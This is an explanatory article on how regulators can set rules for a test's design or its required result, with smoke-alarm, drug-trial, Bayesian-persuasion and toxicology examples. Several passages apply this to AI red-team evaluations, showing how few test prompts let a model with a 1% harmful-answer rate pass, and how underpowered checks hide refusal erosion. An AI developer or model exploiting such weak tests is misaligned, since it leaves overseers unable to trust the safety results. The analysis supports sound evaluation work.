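# Regulating how a test is designed or what result it must show

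## What is the difference between regulating a test's design and regulating its result?

Many regulators judge a product by tests that its maker ran or paid for. A drug company submits its own clinical trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models test their own systems for dangerous abilities before release. The applicant, meaning the party that wants approval and supplies the test, gains from a favourable result, so the regulator usually sets rules for the test. These rules come in two kinds. A design rule governs how the applicant builds the test, including how many trials it runs, under what conditions, and how small an effect the test must be able to detect. A result cutoff is a pass/fail line that the reported result must meet.

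Suppose a regulator wants smoke alarms that fail to sound in at most 10% of fires, and a maker tests its alarm by lighting 100 fires and counting the failures. A design rule might require at least 20 fires of each of five kinds: smouldering upholstery, paper, cooking oil, wiring and wood. A result cutoff might require that the alarm fail no more than 10 times in 100. A very bad alarm can satisfy the design rule, since the rule covers only the fires, not how the alarm performs. If the cutoff is a rate and the regulator doesn't set the number of fires, a maker can satisfy it with one failure in ten fires.

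Factory inspectors have long used rules that set both a test's design and its required result. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the (n, c) plan, in which inspectors draw n items from a lot and reject the lot if more than c are defective. Together, the alarm rules make a (100, 10) plan.

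Rules on a test's design and rules on its result both govern the evidence about a product. A rule on the product itself, such as a requirement that every alarm have a backup battery, applies to the maker whatever any test shows.

### What 100 trials can show

The number of fires is the sample size. If the alarm stays silent in 8 of the 100 fires, the best single estimate of its true failure rate is 8%, but an alarm with a somewhat better or worse true rate could easily have produced the same count. A confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, and for 8 silences in 100 the 95% interval runs from 3.5% to 15.2%. The method used to calculate a 95% interval produces ranges that contain the true rate at least 95 times in 100. Small samples give very wide ranges. *Tables of Confidence Limits for Proportions* (Faust, 1990), a reference work for the US Air Force, gives an upper limit of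 30.8% for a product that failed in none of 10 trials. A product that fails 30.8% of the time still gets through ten independent trials without a failure about once in 40 attempts, which is the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at its upper end.

A bad product can meet a cutoff by luck, which is a false pass, and a good product can miss it. If an alarm passes when it stays silent in 10 or fewer of 100 test fires, one that truly fails in 15% of fires has about a 10% chance of passing. One that truly fails in 5% of fires has about a 1% chance of being rejected. NIST calls the chance of accepting a bad lot the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good lot the producer's risk. Typical plans set each between 1% and 20%.

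Significance level and power describe the same two errors in terms of a statistical test. The test starts by assuming a null hypothesis and rejects it only if the data would be surprising were it true. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the alarm fails in exactly 10% of fires, the most the regulator allows. Such an alarm would stay silent in 16 or more of 100 fires only about 4% of the time. If the regulator sets the significance level at 5%, accepting up to a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis, then it needs at least 16 silences to conclude that the alarm is over the limit.

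Power is the chance that the test rejects the null hypothesis when some stated alternative is true. If the test uses 100 fires and rejects at 16 or more silences, it has 87% power against an alarm that fails 20% of the time, but only 43% against one that fails 15% of the time. A claim that a test "has 80% power" is therefore incomplete without the effect it is supposed to detect.

Once someone does name it, the power requirement fixes the sample size. NIST gives a formula for the smallest adequate sample in a one-sided test:

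N ≥ [ (z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ ]²

Here p₀ is the rate under the null hypothesis, p₁ is the rate the test should detect, and δ is the gap between them. The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on the significance level and the power, and are 1.645 and 0.842 for a 5% level and 80% power. With p₀ at 10% and p₁ at 20%, the formula gives 69 fires. NIST also describes a correction that adds 1/δ, or 10 more fires. A regulator who demanded "80% power to detect a 20% failure rate" would in effect require about 79 fires.

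This arithmetic doesn't help if the maker tests the wrong kinds of fire. Coverage is the share of relevant situations that the test exercises. If all 100 fires burn paper, the test covers one kind of fire in five, or 20%, and lighting another thousand paper fires would only make the result for paper more precise. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) likewise treats having enough trials and having test inputs that represent real use as separate requirements for tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour.

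### Three kinds of cutoff

A regulator could apply the rule "The alarm must fail in no more than 10% of fires" to a test result in at least three ways, which give very different answers for the same 100 fires.

| Cutoff applied to | Condition for approval | Most silences allowed in 100 fires |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Observed failure rate is 10% or less | 10 |
| Statistical significance | Observed rate is not significantly above 10% (5% level) | 15 |
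| Confidence bound | Upper end of the one-sided 95% interval is below 10% | 4 |

A cutoff on the raw score takes no account of the margin of error. Under the significance cutoff in the table, the maker fails the test only if the data prove the alarm bad, so uncertainty works in the maker's favour. A confidence-bound cutoff applies the line to the unfavourable end of the margin of error, so the maker has to prove the alarm good. Between 5 and 15 silences, the data don't prove the alarm either good or bad, and the result depends on which of the three cutoffs is used. A smaller sample widens this range, so the effect of shrinking the test also depends on the cutoff.

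NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives an example of this disagreement. Inspectors find 13% of 200 items defective, which puts the raw score over the 10% limit. But the one-sided 95% interval starts at 9.6%, so they cannot reject the hypothesis that the true rate is 10% or lower. The same formula gives a one-sided upper bound of about 17%, so a rule requiring that bound to be within the limit would reject the process by a wide margin.

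Mathematically, a confidence-bound cutoff is a significance test with a different null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data reject it. An alarm with four silences passes in the table because an alarm that fails in exactly 10% of fires would stay silent four times or fewer only 2.4% of the time, so the data reject the hypothesis that this alarm is at the limit. In drug trials, the usual significance cutoff tests the claim that the drug does nothing, and a very large trial can reject that claim even when the effect is too small to matter to any patient. A confidence-bound cutoff can demand more, because the regulator can set the limit at an effect large enough to matter.

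For Covid-19 vaccines, the FDA set two cutoffs for the result. The estimated efficacy, which is the proportional reduction in disease compared with a placebo, had to be at least 50%, and the lower end of its confidence interval had to be above 30%. A vaccine whose estimate was high by chance because there were few cases would meet the first cutoff and miss the second. The agency also set a design rule, which RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported as a safety database of at least 3,000 vaccinated people. A side effect that affects one recipient in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000. The agency later dropped the 50% cutoff and asked only for estimates and intervals that were "appropriately justified", according to an update listed with Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*.

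### Proving a benefit and ruling out a danger

The vaccine rules set two different tasks. The efficacy trial had to show protection, while the safety database had to be capable of revealing harms, though the applicant was better off if it revealed none. A test meant to show that a product lacks a harm or a dangerous capability is a rule-out test. The alarm test is also one, since the maker wants to find few cases in which the alarm stays silent.

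In a benefit trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect, and approval depends on rejecting it. The significance level therefore directly caps the risk of passing a drug that doesn't work, whatever the sample size, and power is the chance that a drug that works will pass. FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), non-binding guidance written jointly for Europe, Japan and the United States, gives the conventions as a 5% or lower chance of wrongly declaring an effect and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real one. The guidance notes that keeping the second figure low is "in the sponsor's interest". Patients also lose when a weak trial fails to show that a good drug works, but the company sponsoring the trial loses its product, so it has its own reason to run a trial of adequate size.

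A rule-out test reverses this. If the null hypothesis is "no harm" and the applicant passes whenever the test fails to reject it, a false pass is a failure to detect real harm. The public's protection then depends on the test's power rather than its significance level, and the applicant has no commercial reason to increase that power. The guidance reflects this in its advice on safety data. Where investigators use hypothesis tests, the FDA regards missed effects as usually the greater concern, and it prefers confidence intervals to tests because an interval shows how little a trial can establish about rare events.

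The word "power" is confusing here because its meaning depends on which hypothesis statisticians are trying to establish. A careful rule-out test often takes "the product is dangerous" as its null hypothesis and requires the applicant to disprove it. Power is then the chance that a safe product is cleared, which again protects the applicant. Detection power avoids this confusion because it always means the chance that a rule-out test flags a product that really is dangerous, however the hypotheses are written. Under the significance cutoff, the 100 fires had 87% detection power against the alarm that fails one time in five.

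Kaur works out a version for AI models. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts in some category, and the regulator passes only models that give no harmful answers in the test. With 299 independent prompts, fewer than 5% of such models would pass, so the test has just over 95% power to detect a 1% harm rate. With 100 prompts, more than a third would pass.

Reports of "no significant difference" often leave out that the test had little power to detect one. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of AI models that train on their own output, includes a set of harmful requests for checking whether such training makes a model less likely to refuse. With ten requests, refusals appeared to fall by 10 percentage points. With fifty, the smallest change the check could detect at 80% power was about 11 points, slightly more than the change in question. The paper therefore reports neither an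 erosion of safety nor its absence, only that any change is smaller than roughly 11 points, which could be nothing or enough to matter. An applicant in a rule-out test would be tempted to report the same finding, truthfully, as "no loss of safety detected".

Drug regulators faced this problem in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. Regulatory guidance calls it inappropriate to conclude that two drugs are equivalent because a test found no significant difference between them. The applicant should instead specify a margin in advance, the largest difference that doctors could accept, and show that the confidence interval rules out the new drug being worse by more than that. In 2008, the FDA recommended that applicants for diabetes drugs rule out an 80% increase in cardiovascular risk before approval. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio,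 the risk on the drug divided by the risk without it, should be below 1.8. A safe drug could fail this test if the trial recorded too few heart attacks and strokes to narrow the interval. The FDA later published draft guidance that no longer recommended ruling out a fixed level of risk for every new diabetes drug.

A margin does not correct for sloppy testing. When patients skip doses or drop out of a trial, the treated and untreated groups grow more alike. In a trial meant to show a benefit, this usually hurts the applicant by making the effect harder to detect. In a trial meant to show that two treatments are alike, many flaws in design or conduct push the result towards that conclusion, according to the guidance. Sloppiness also helps an alarm maker who forgets to light some of the difficult fires, or an AI developer who makes little effort to get a model to do the most harmful things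 it can.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising the chance of approval without making the product better or the evidence more informative. It need not involve dishonesty or breaking a rule. The maker of the 15% alarm has about a 10% chance of meeting the raw-score cutoff with one set of 100 fires. If it runs five sets and submits the best, its chance rises to about 41%, although the alarm is the same and the evidence describes it less accurately. Lighting only the kinds of fire the alarm handles well is gaming for the same reason.

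An applicant can improve its odds of passing without gaming the test. Under the confidence-bound cutoff, a good alarm with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 44% chance of passing a test of 100 fires and a more than 90% chance of passing a test of 300. The larger test also gives the regulator a more precise estimate of the failure rate. Fitting a better sensor isn't gaming either, since it improves the odds by improving the alarm.

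Some cases are harder to classify. An alarm maker might tune its sensor to the five kinds of fire in the design rule. This makes a better alarm if most home fires are of those kinds. Otherwise it improves little besides the test score, and the regulator cannot tell from the score whether the alarm is better.

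## When do the two kinds of rule do the same job?

A design rule and a result cutoff can lead an applicant to run exactly the same test when the cutoff is a belief cutoff. A belief cutoff applies to the probability that the product is safe given the result, not to the score itself. To apply one, a regulator starts with a prior, the probability it gives to the product being safe before any test, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

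The standard model comes from economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses and forensic tests to use, the judge sees that choice, and the prosecutor must report the outcome honestly. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows this and still convicts all 60, because an incriminating result makes guilt exactly 50% likely.

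*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) recasts the model as one in which a drug company seeks FDA approval for a drug that is either effective or ineffective. In a rule-out test, the product is either safe or dangerous.

### Deriving the applicant's best test

Let m be the prior probability that the product is safe and p the belief the regulator requires before it approves. The applicant may choose any test, however weak. Pass/fail tests are enough for the analysis, since Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an applicant can do as well with a test whose results simply recommend a decision. Let a be the chance that a safe product passes and b the chance that a dangerous one does, so that detection power is 1 − b. Then:

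belief after a pass = ma / (ma + (1 − m)b)

chance of approval = ma + (1 − m)b

Raising a increases both quantities, so the applicant sets it to 1 and every safe product passes. Raising b increases the chance of approval but lowers the belief after a pass. The applicant therefore raises b until the belief falls to exactly p, which gives:

b = m(1 − p) / (p(1 − m))

With the prosecutor's numbers, m = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the formula gives 3/7, as it should.

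Suppose that 70% of products are safe and the regulator requires a 90% belief that a product is safe. The formula gives b = 0.26, so out of 100 products, all 70 safe ones pass and so do about 8 of the 30 dangerous ones. About 90% of the products that pass are safe (70 out of 78), and the test has 74% detection power. If the regulator instead required 74% detection power and approved whatever passed, the applicant would still want every safe product to pass and as many dangerous ones as the rule allowed. It would choose the same test, and the regulator would approve the same products.

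Only dangerous products fail this test, so a failure proves the product is dangerous. A pass leaves the regulator's belief exactly at the approval threshold. A regulator that rejected ties at this threshold would gain almost nothing, because the applicant could lower b slightly. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) gives conditions under which how the regulator breaks ties makes no difference to the applicant.

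A belief cutoff set at the regulator's true break-even point does the public little good. Suppose the regulator thinks approving a dangerous product is nine times as bad as approving a safe one is good. It then breaks even on approving a product that it believes is 90% likely to be safe. In the example, the harm from 7.8 dangerous approvals cancels the benefit from 70 safe ones, so the regulator would do equally well by rejecting everything. If it committed in advance to requiring 99% detection power, it would approve the same 70 safe products and only 0.3 dangerous ones. Committing to a belief cutoff of 99.6% would have the same effect. Either rule helps because it commits the regulator to a stricter standard than it would choose after seeing the result.

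Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, prove a general version of this. A regulator who can commit to a rule covering both the test and its result can get the applicant to run the best feasible test, as long as the regulator knows which tests are feasible. One way is to threaten the applicant with the worst outcome if it runs a lesser test. If the regulator overestimates what applicants can do, good products fail because their applicants can't run the required test. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study applicants who privately know which tests are possible and can hide the better ones. Over some ranges, the regulator's best policy gives an applicant no extra reward for revealing a better test.

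### The same cutoff at different priors

The 74% figure depends on the prior share of products that are safe. If only 30% are safe, a belief cutoff of 90% requires 95% detection power. A fixed design rule requires the same power whatever the prior, so the probability that a passing product is safe changes with the prior.

| Share of products that are safe | Detection power that a 90% belief cutoff forces | Belief after a pass under a fixed 90% power rule |
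|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 81% |
| 50% | 89% | 91% |
| 70% | 74% | 96% |
| 85% | 37% | 98% |
| 90% | 0% | 99% |

In the bottom row, the regulator is already confident enough that the product is safe to approve it without a test, so the belief cutoff doesn't require the applicant to run one. The fixed rule still requires a strong test. In the top row, the fixed rule is too weak, because almost one in five approved products is dangerous.

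A belief cutoff therefore concentrates testing on the products that look riskiest, which is an advantage only when the prior is right. If the regulator assumes that 70% of products are safe when only 30% are, the applicant's test will have 74% detection power, and a product that passes will have a 62% chance of being safe, though the regulator will calculate 90%. A design rule derived from the same mistaken prior would do no better, but one set without reference to the prior, such as 95% detection power for every product, would at least not weaken when the regulator became too optimistic.

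### What a pass means when the claim is a benefit

The same formula applies to a trial meant to show that a drug works, with working drugs replacing safe products and useless drugs replacing dangerous ones. The significance cutoff fixes b, and a is now power in its usual sense. About 2.5% of useless drugs pass a two-sided test at the conventional 5% level, since half of the test's false positives make the drug look harmful.

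Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 drugs tested work. At 80% power, 80 working drugs pass along with 22.5 useless ones, so a drug that passes has a 78% chance of working. At 20% power, 20 working drugs pass along with the same number of useless ones, and the chance falls to 47%. A regulator who looked only at the significance cutoff would treat both sets of passing drugs alike, because both met it.

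In this example, a belief cutoff of 75% would require at least 68% power. A single trial could not meet a cutoff of 90%, since even perfect power would raise the belief only to 82%. To meet that cutoff, the regulator would have to let fewer useless drugs through, for example by requiring a second trial. According to *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025), the FDA and drug companies have read the legal standard of "substantial evidence" as two randomised trials that are each significant at the 5% level. If the trials are independent, fewer than one useless drug in 1,000 passes both. A drug that passes both then has a 99% chance of working if each trial has 80% power, and an 88% chance if each has 20% power. Repeating the trial therefore keeps a pass fairly reliable even when power is low, but at 20% power only 4 of the 100 working drugs would get through. It also doesn't correct a flaw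 that both trials share, such as an outcome measure that exaggerates the drug's benefit.

The share of drugs that work also depends on who applies. If a trial costs C and approval brings revenue R, a company profits on average from submitting a drug it knows is useless whenever the chance of passing by luck exceeds C/R. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) argues that the regulator should set that chance at roughly C/(4R). For a $50 million trial and $1 billion in revenue, this would be 1.25%, half what the conventional test allows.

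### Where the equivalence breaks

The derivation relied on the assumptions that the regulator and the applicant share a prior, that the regulator sees the test's design, and that the applicant reports honestly, has one attempt and pays nothing to test.

A shared prior is the hardest of these conditions to secure. Suppose the applicant thinks 70% of such products are safe and the regulator thinks 50%. The applicant believes a test with 74% detection power is enough to meet the belief cutoff, but a pass on that test raises the regulator's belief only to 79%. A belief cutoff gives the applicant a reason to argue about the prior. If the applicant persuades the regulator to move from 70% to 80%, the required detection power falls from 74% to 56% without any change to the product. Under a design rule, the parties have no prior to argue over once the regulator has fixed the required detection power.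 *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses persuasion between parties who start from different beliefs, and one of its examples is a pharmaceutical company choosing which initial animal tests to run.

Drug regulators have begun to address this problem. In January 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on trials whose main conclusion rests on Bayesian methods, which combine a prior with the trial data. According to Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, the FDA expects explicit success criteria, a justified prior, and an advance assessment of how often the design would reach the right answer. Companies may depart from conventional error rates if the FDA agrees. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), the company must also fix its decision thresholds beforehand, and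 most successful Bayesian submissions so far have kept the usual cap on false positives. In practice, then, the rule is mostly a belief cutoff that must also meet a conventional error rate.

The regulator must also see the design, because otherwise it cannot calculate what a pass means. If it saw only the word "pass", every applicant would prefer a test that nothing could fail, and a regulator who understood this would ignore the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider medical research one of the best fits for their model. Major journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone, drug companies must submit their designs to the FDA in advance, and a departure from the design invalidates the study. Even with registration, the number of patients is easier to check than how hard the staff looked for side effects, so a regulator may be able to enforce a rule on sample size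 while lacking the facts it needs to calculate a belief. Some models also let the regulator dictate part of the test. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (2021) analyses a two-phase trial in which the sender does not control the second phase and can influence the final belief only through its choice for the first.

Honest reporting does not require the applicant to disclose every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome stays the same if the applicant may withhold a result, provided that whatever it does report is verifiable and the regulator knows which test it ran, because the regulator treats a missing result as bad news. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) finds that a sender who cannot commit to a test may still do as well as one who can by sending verifiable messages, and that the condition for this always holds when the decision is yes or no. Falsifying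 results, however, breaks the link between the design and the result on which both rules depend.

Repeated attempts need not cause trouble if the regulator sees them all. Kamenica (2019) explains in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* that a plan to investigate further after certain results is just a more elaborate first test. A belief cutoff accounts for this automatically, but a rule that requires 74% detection power in each test does not. With two independent attempts at that power, a dangerous product passes at least once 45% of the time.

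If testing were free, an applicant with a benefit to prove would choose perfect power, so low power in drug trials reflects the cost of trials. In a rule-out test, the applicant already has a reason to keep detection power low, and cost only strengthens it. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extend the persuasion model to tests whose cost rises with the amount of uncertainty they remove.

### Why a cutoff on the score is a different rule

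Most result cutoffs in use apply to a score, and the equivalence doesn't hold for these. Suppose the smoke alarm is either good, failing in 5% of fires, or bad, failing in 20%, with a 70% chance that it is good. The 10% cutoff applies to the raw score, and the maker chooses how many fires to light.

The maker could meet the cutoff with any of these three tests. If it lit 100 fires, a good alarm would pass about 99% of the time and a bad one less than 1% of the time, so a pass would be strong evidence that the alarm is good, and the maker's overall chance of approval would be 69%. If it lit one fire, a good alarm would pass 95% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. The chance of approval would rise to about 90%, but a pass would raise the regulator's belief that the alarm is good only from 70% to 73%. If the maker held a smoking rag directly under the sensor, any alarm that worked at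 all would sound, so a pass would leave the regulator's belief at 70%.

A regulator with a 90% belief cutoff would read the same results differently:

| Fires lit | Most silences under the 10% score cutoff | Most silences under a 90% belief cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No result is good enough |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

With 100 fires the two cutoffs agree, because fixing the test and the prior makes each score correspond to one degree of belief. If only 30% of alarms were good, the belief cutoff would allow 9 silences in 100 instead of 10. A score cutoff can therefore replace a belief cutoff only when combined with a design rule, and only for the prior the regulator assumed when setting the score cutoff.

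### When a higher standard produces better information

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) appears more favourable to cutoffs. It shows that sellers who choose their own tests set the pass mark too low, and that a regulator can make the market better informed by raising it.

In their model, a seller doesn't know the quality of its product and chooses a test in private. With some probability, the test gives no verifiable result. The seller then decides whether to disclose what it has, and buyers pay the expected quality given what they see. A seller with a bad result can withhold it and claim that the test gave none. Buyers learn which test the seller ran only if it discloses the result.

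DeMarzo and colleagues prove that the seller ends up choosing the test that minimizes what buyers will pay when it stays silent, which they call the minimum principle. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, tests give no result a quarter of the time, and buyers expect sellers to use a pass mark of 10. Few products fail such an easy test, so buyers assume that most silent sellers were merely unlucky and pay them 39.6. A seller who secretly switched to a pass mark of 33 would still get 39.6 when silent, because buyers couldn't see the switch, and would get about 67 when it passed. Its average price would be 53, more than the average quality of 50. Sellers would keep switching until the pass mark reached 33, where the price for silent sellers is also 33, the lowest that any pass mark produces. Sellers end up no better off on average, because buyers expect this pass mark and adjust what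 they pay.

This pressure favours informative tests, since a more reliable and more precise test makes a seller's silence more suspicious. But it applies only at the low end of the range of results. A seller who would disclose either a 60 or an 80 gains nothing on average from a test that distinguishes them, so a pass/fail test serves that seller as well as a detailed one. If the pass/fail test is cheaper or more likely to produce a result, sellers will choose it.

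The pass mark sellers settle on is too low for buyers. A product of quality 35 passes and sells for 67, the average quality of passing products, although its quality is much closer to 33, the price silent sellers get. Prices would track quality better if that product failed. The best pass mark is halfway between the two prices it produces, or 58 in the example. Passing products then sell for 79 and silent sellers' products for 37, and prices capture 46% of the variation in quality instead of 33%. If the regulator makes 58 the minimum pass mark, sellers choose exactly 58. DeMarzo and colleagues also find that when testing costs differ between sellers, a slightly higher standard saves money because fewer sellers pay for a test.

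This result depends on several assumptions, and some fit approval by a regulator badly. The most important is that the pass marks all apply to the same underlying measurement, so the seller can change the mark but cannot swap difficult fires for easy ones. If the rule leaves the design open, as in the alarm example, a higher mark could lead the maker to choose an easier test. The standard also applies to the worst product that passes, whereas a belief cutoff applies to the average of all products that pass. In the example, a pass mark of 20 would be enough to give passing products an average quality of 60.

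The hidden choice of test also matters. If buyers could always see which test a seller had run, the seller would be indifferent between tests and would skip testing if it cost anything. Secrecy pushes sellers towards informative tests, so a regulator who reviews designs in advance removes that pressure and has to replace it with a rule. It must also be possible for a result to be missing. If every test gave a verifiable result, sellers would choose the lowest possible pass mark, and passing could mean nothing.

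Finally, sellers' income in the model rises in proportion to how good buyers believe the product is. An applicant for approval is usually either approved or rejected, and gains nothing from a rise in belief that falls short of the approval threshold. DeMarzo and colleagues show that the choice of test depends on the shape of the payoff, with sellers who dislike risk choosing easier tests and sellers who have a good alternative to selling choosing harder ones. The model therefore suits voluntary quality marks better than licences that a seller needs before it can sell.

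## Why can a cutoff on results reward a weak test?

Under a raw-score cutoff, lighting one fire gave the alarm maker a better chance of approval than lighting 100. Smaller cuts in the number of fires can also raise a bad alarm's chance of approval. Suppose the regulator considers an alarm that fails in 10% of fires unacceptable. An alarm passes if it fails in at most 5% of its test fires, and the maker chooses how many fires to light. With 100 fires, the rule allows five failures and the bad alarm passes 6% of the time. With 20 fires, it allows one failure and the bad alarm passes 39% of the time.

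The good alarm passes 98% of the time with 100 fires and 94% with 20, so the size of the test hardly matters to its maker. A maker who thinks its alarm is equally likely to be good or bad has a 52% chance of approval with 100 fires and a 67% chance with 20.

This happens because the observed rate varies more around the true rate in a small test. The bad alarm's true rate is above the 5% line, so it needs luck to pass, and it is more likely to be lucky over a few fires than over many. A stricter line doesn't solve the problem, because even if the regulator allowed no silences, the bad alarm would still pass a test of five fires 59% of the time.

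The bad alarm's chance of passing doesn't rise smoothly as the test shrinks, because the number of silences must be a whole number. With 19 fires, a single silence is more than 5%, so the bad alarm passes only 14% of the time. With 20 fires, a single silence is exactly 5%, which is allowed, so the bad alarm is nearly three times as likely to pass.

### Finding no difference

A regulator could pass the alarm unless it does significantly worse than a good one, instead of setting a cutoff score. This no-difference cutoff is a significance cutoff whose null hypothesis is that the alarm fails 2% of the time, like a good one, and it makes small tests even more attractive.

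With 20 fires, a good alarm stays silent at least twice about 6% of the time. Two silences are therefore not significant at the 5% level, and the regulator can flag only an alarm that stays silent three or more times. An alarm that fails in 2 of 20 fires has an observed failure rate of 10%, the rate the regulator considers unacceptable, yet its maker can truthfully report no significant difference from a good alarm. The table gives each alarm's chance of passing under this rule, under the 5% raw-score cutoff, and under a 95% confidence-bound cutoff with a limit of 10%.

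| Fires lit | Alarm | Raw score at most 5% | No significant difference from 2% | Upper bound below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bad | 59% | 92% | 0% |
| 5 | Good | 90% | Over 99% | 0% |
| 20 | Bad | 39% | 68% | 0% |
| 20 | Good | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| 100 | Bad | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| 100 | Good | 98% | 98% | 95% |

With 100 fires, the three rules give similar results. With 20 fires, the no-difference cutoff passes two-thirds of bad alarms, while the confidence-bound cutoff passes no alarms.

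Medical researchers have often mistaken a small trial's failure to find a difference for proof that there is none. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with an older treatment for bleeding veins. According to a calculation reported with the trial, it needed 1,800 patients, but it included only 100. If the treatments had differed by the amount the investigators considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of finding a significant difference, about the same as if the treatments were identical. The investigators concluded that the two were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points. *A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) found that misreadings of non-significant results were still common in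 randomised trials.

### How many clean trials are enough?

A cutoff on a confidence bound can reject a perfect score. If an alarm sounds in all 20 of its test fires, the upper bound on its failure rate is 13.9%, so the regulator cannot rule out a failure rate of 10%.

The smallest test that can pass follows from the chance of a clean run. An alarm with failure rate p sounds in any one fire with probability 1 − p, and in n independent fires with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a clean run to rule out the rate p with 95% confidence, an alarm that fails at that rate must have at most a 5% chance of producing one:

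(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 10%, the right-hand side is 28.4, so the maker needs at least 29 fires.

The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised a shortcut for this calculation in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper bound after n clean trials is about 3/n. This "rule of three" is fairly accurate even at 20 trials, where it gives 15% instead of 14%.

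*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations, for a series of roughly 750 patients, to 12 in 100, for a series of roughly 25. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call a keyhole operation the method of choice based on a single such series.

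Ruling out a rarer harm takes proportionally more clean trials. In Kaur's example, 299 clean prompts rule out a 1% harm rate. Ruling out a 0.1% rate would take 2,995, and a 0.01% rate would take 29,956. The largest of the eight AI test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

If a regulator accepts only runs with no silences, its cutoff becomes a design rule. By the formula, requiring an upper bound below 10% is then the same as requiring at least 29 fires. If the regulator also accepts runs with a few silences, the maker has a reason to light more than 29.

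### Who pays for precision?

The good alarm has only a 56% chance of sounding in 29 fires out of 29. Its maker can improve those odds by running a larger test, which leaves room for a silence or two. These are the smallest tests that allow each number of silences under the 10% bound, leaving out the one that allows three:

| Fires lit | Silences allowed | Chance that the bad alarm passes | Chance that the good alarm passes |
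|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 88% |
| 89 | 4 | 5% | 97% |

Lighting 89 fires instead of 29 raises the good alarm's chance of approval from 56% to 97% and leaves the bad alarm's at about 5%. A maker who thinks its alarm is equally likely to be good or bad would put its chance of approval at 30% with 29 fires and 51% with 89. It would not go on to 100 fires, because the rule would still allow only four silences and the alarm would have 11 more chances to stay silent.

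Under the confidence-bound cutoff, a maker who runs a smaller, less precise test is more likely to fail. Under the raw-score cutoff, the smaller test costs the maker less to run and lets more bad alarms reach the public.

Toxicologists have used both kinds of rule on the same data. To set a safe human intake for a chemical, they give groups of animals different doses and look for harm. Regulators have traditionally taken the "no-observed-adverse-effect level" (NOAEL), the highest dose at which the study finds no significant harm, and divided it by safety factors. The NOAEL is used to limit exposure, not to pass or fail the chemical, but a company that wants to sell the chemical still benefits from a high NOAEL.

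According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (2022), studies with small groups or insensitive methods usually produce higher NOAELs. If no dose has a significant effect, the highest dose in the study becomes the NOAEL. The size of any undetected effect is unknown, and for harms that an animal either suffers or does not, such as a tumour, it can exceed 10%. In a body-weight study described in the previous edition, *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (2017), the NOAEL was 76 milligrams per kilogram, but the confidence interval at that dose allowed a weight loss of up to 4.7%.

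The UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT), a scientific advisory body, argues in *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) that the NOAEL method discourages companies from running larger and better studies, because smaller studies tend to yield higher NOAELs. This argument doesn't show how often companies act on that incentive.

EFSA prefers the benchmark dose, which works like a confidence-bound cutoff. Analysts choose a small effect size in advance, fit a curve to the results at all the doses to estimate the dose that would cause that effect, and use the lower end of the margin of error around the estimate. A study with little information has a wide margin, so the lower end can fall far below the true dose. A company that runs a weak study therefore tends to get a stricter limit.

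COT reports that EFSA, using data from US government studies, found that with its default effect sizes the lower limit of the benchmark dose coincides on average with the NOAEL. A weak study, however, tends to raise the NOAEL and lower the benchmark limit.

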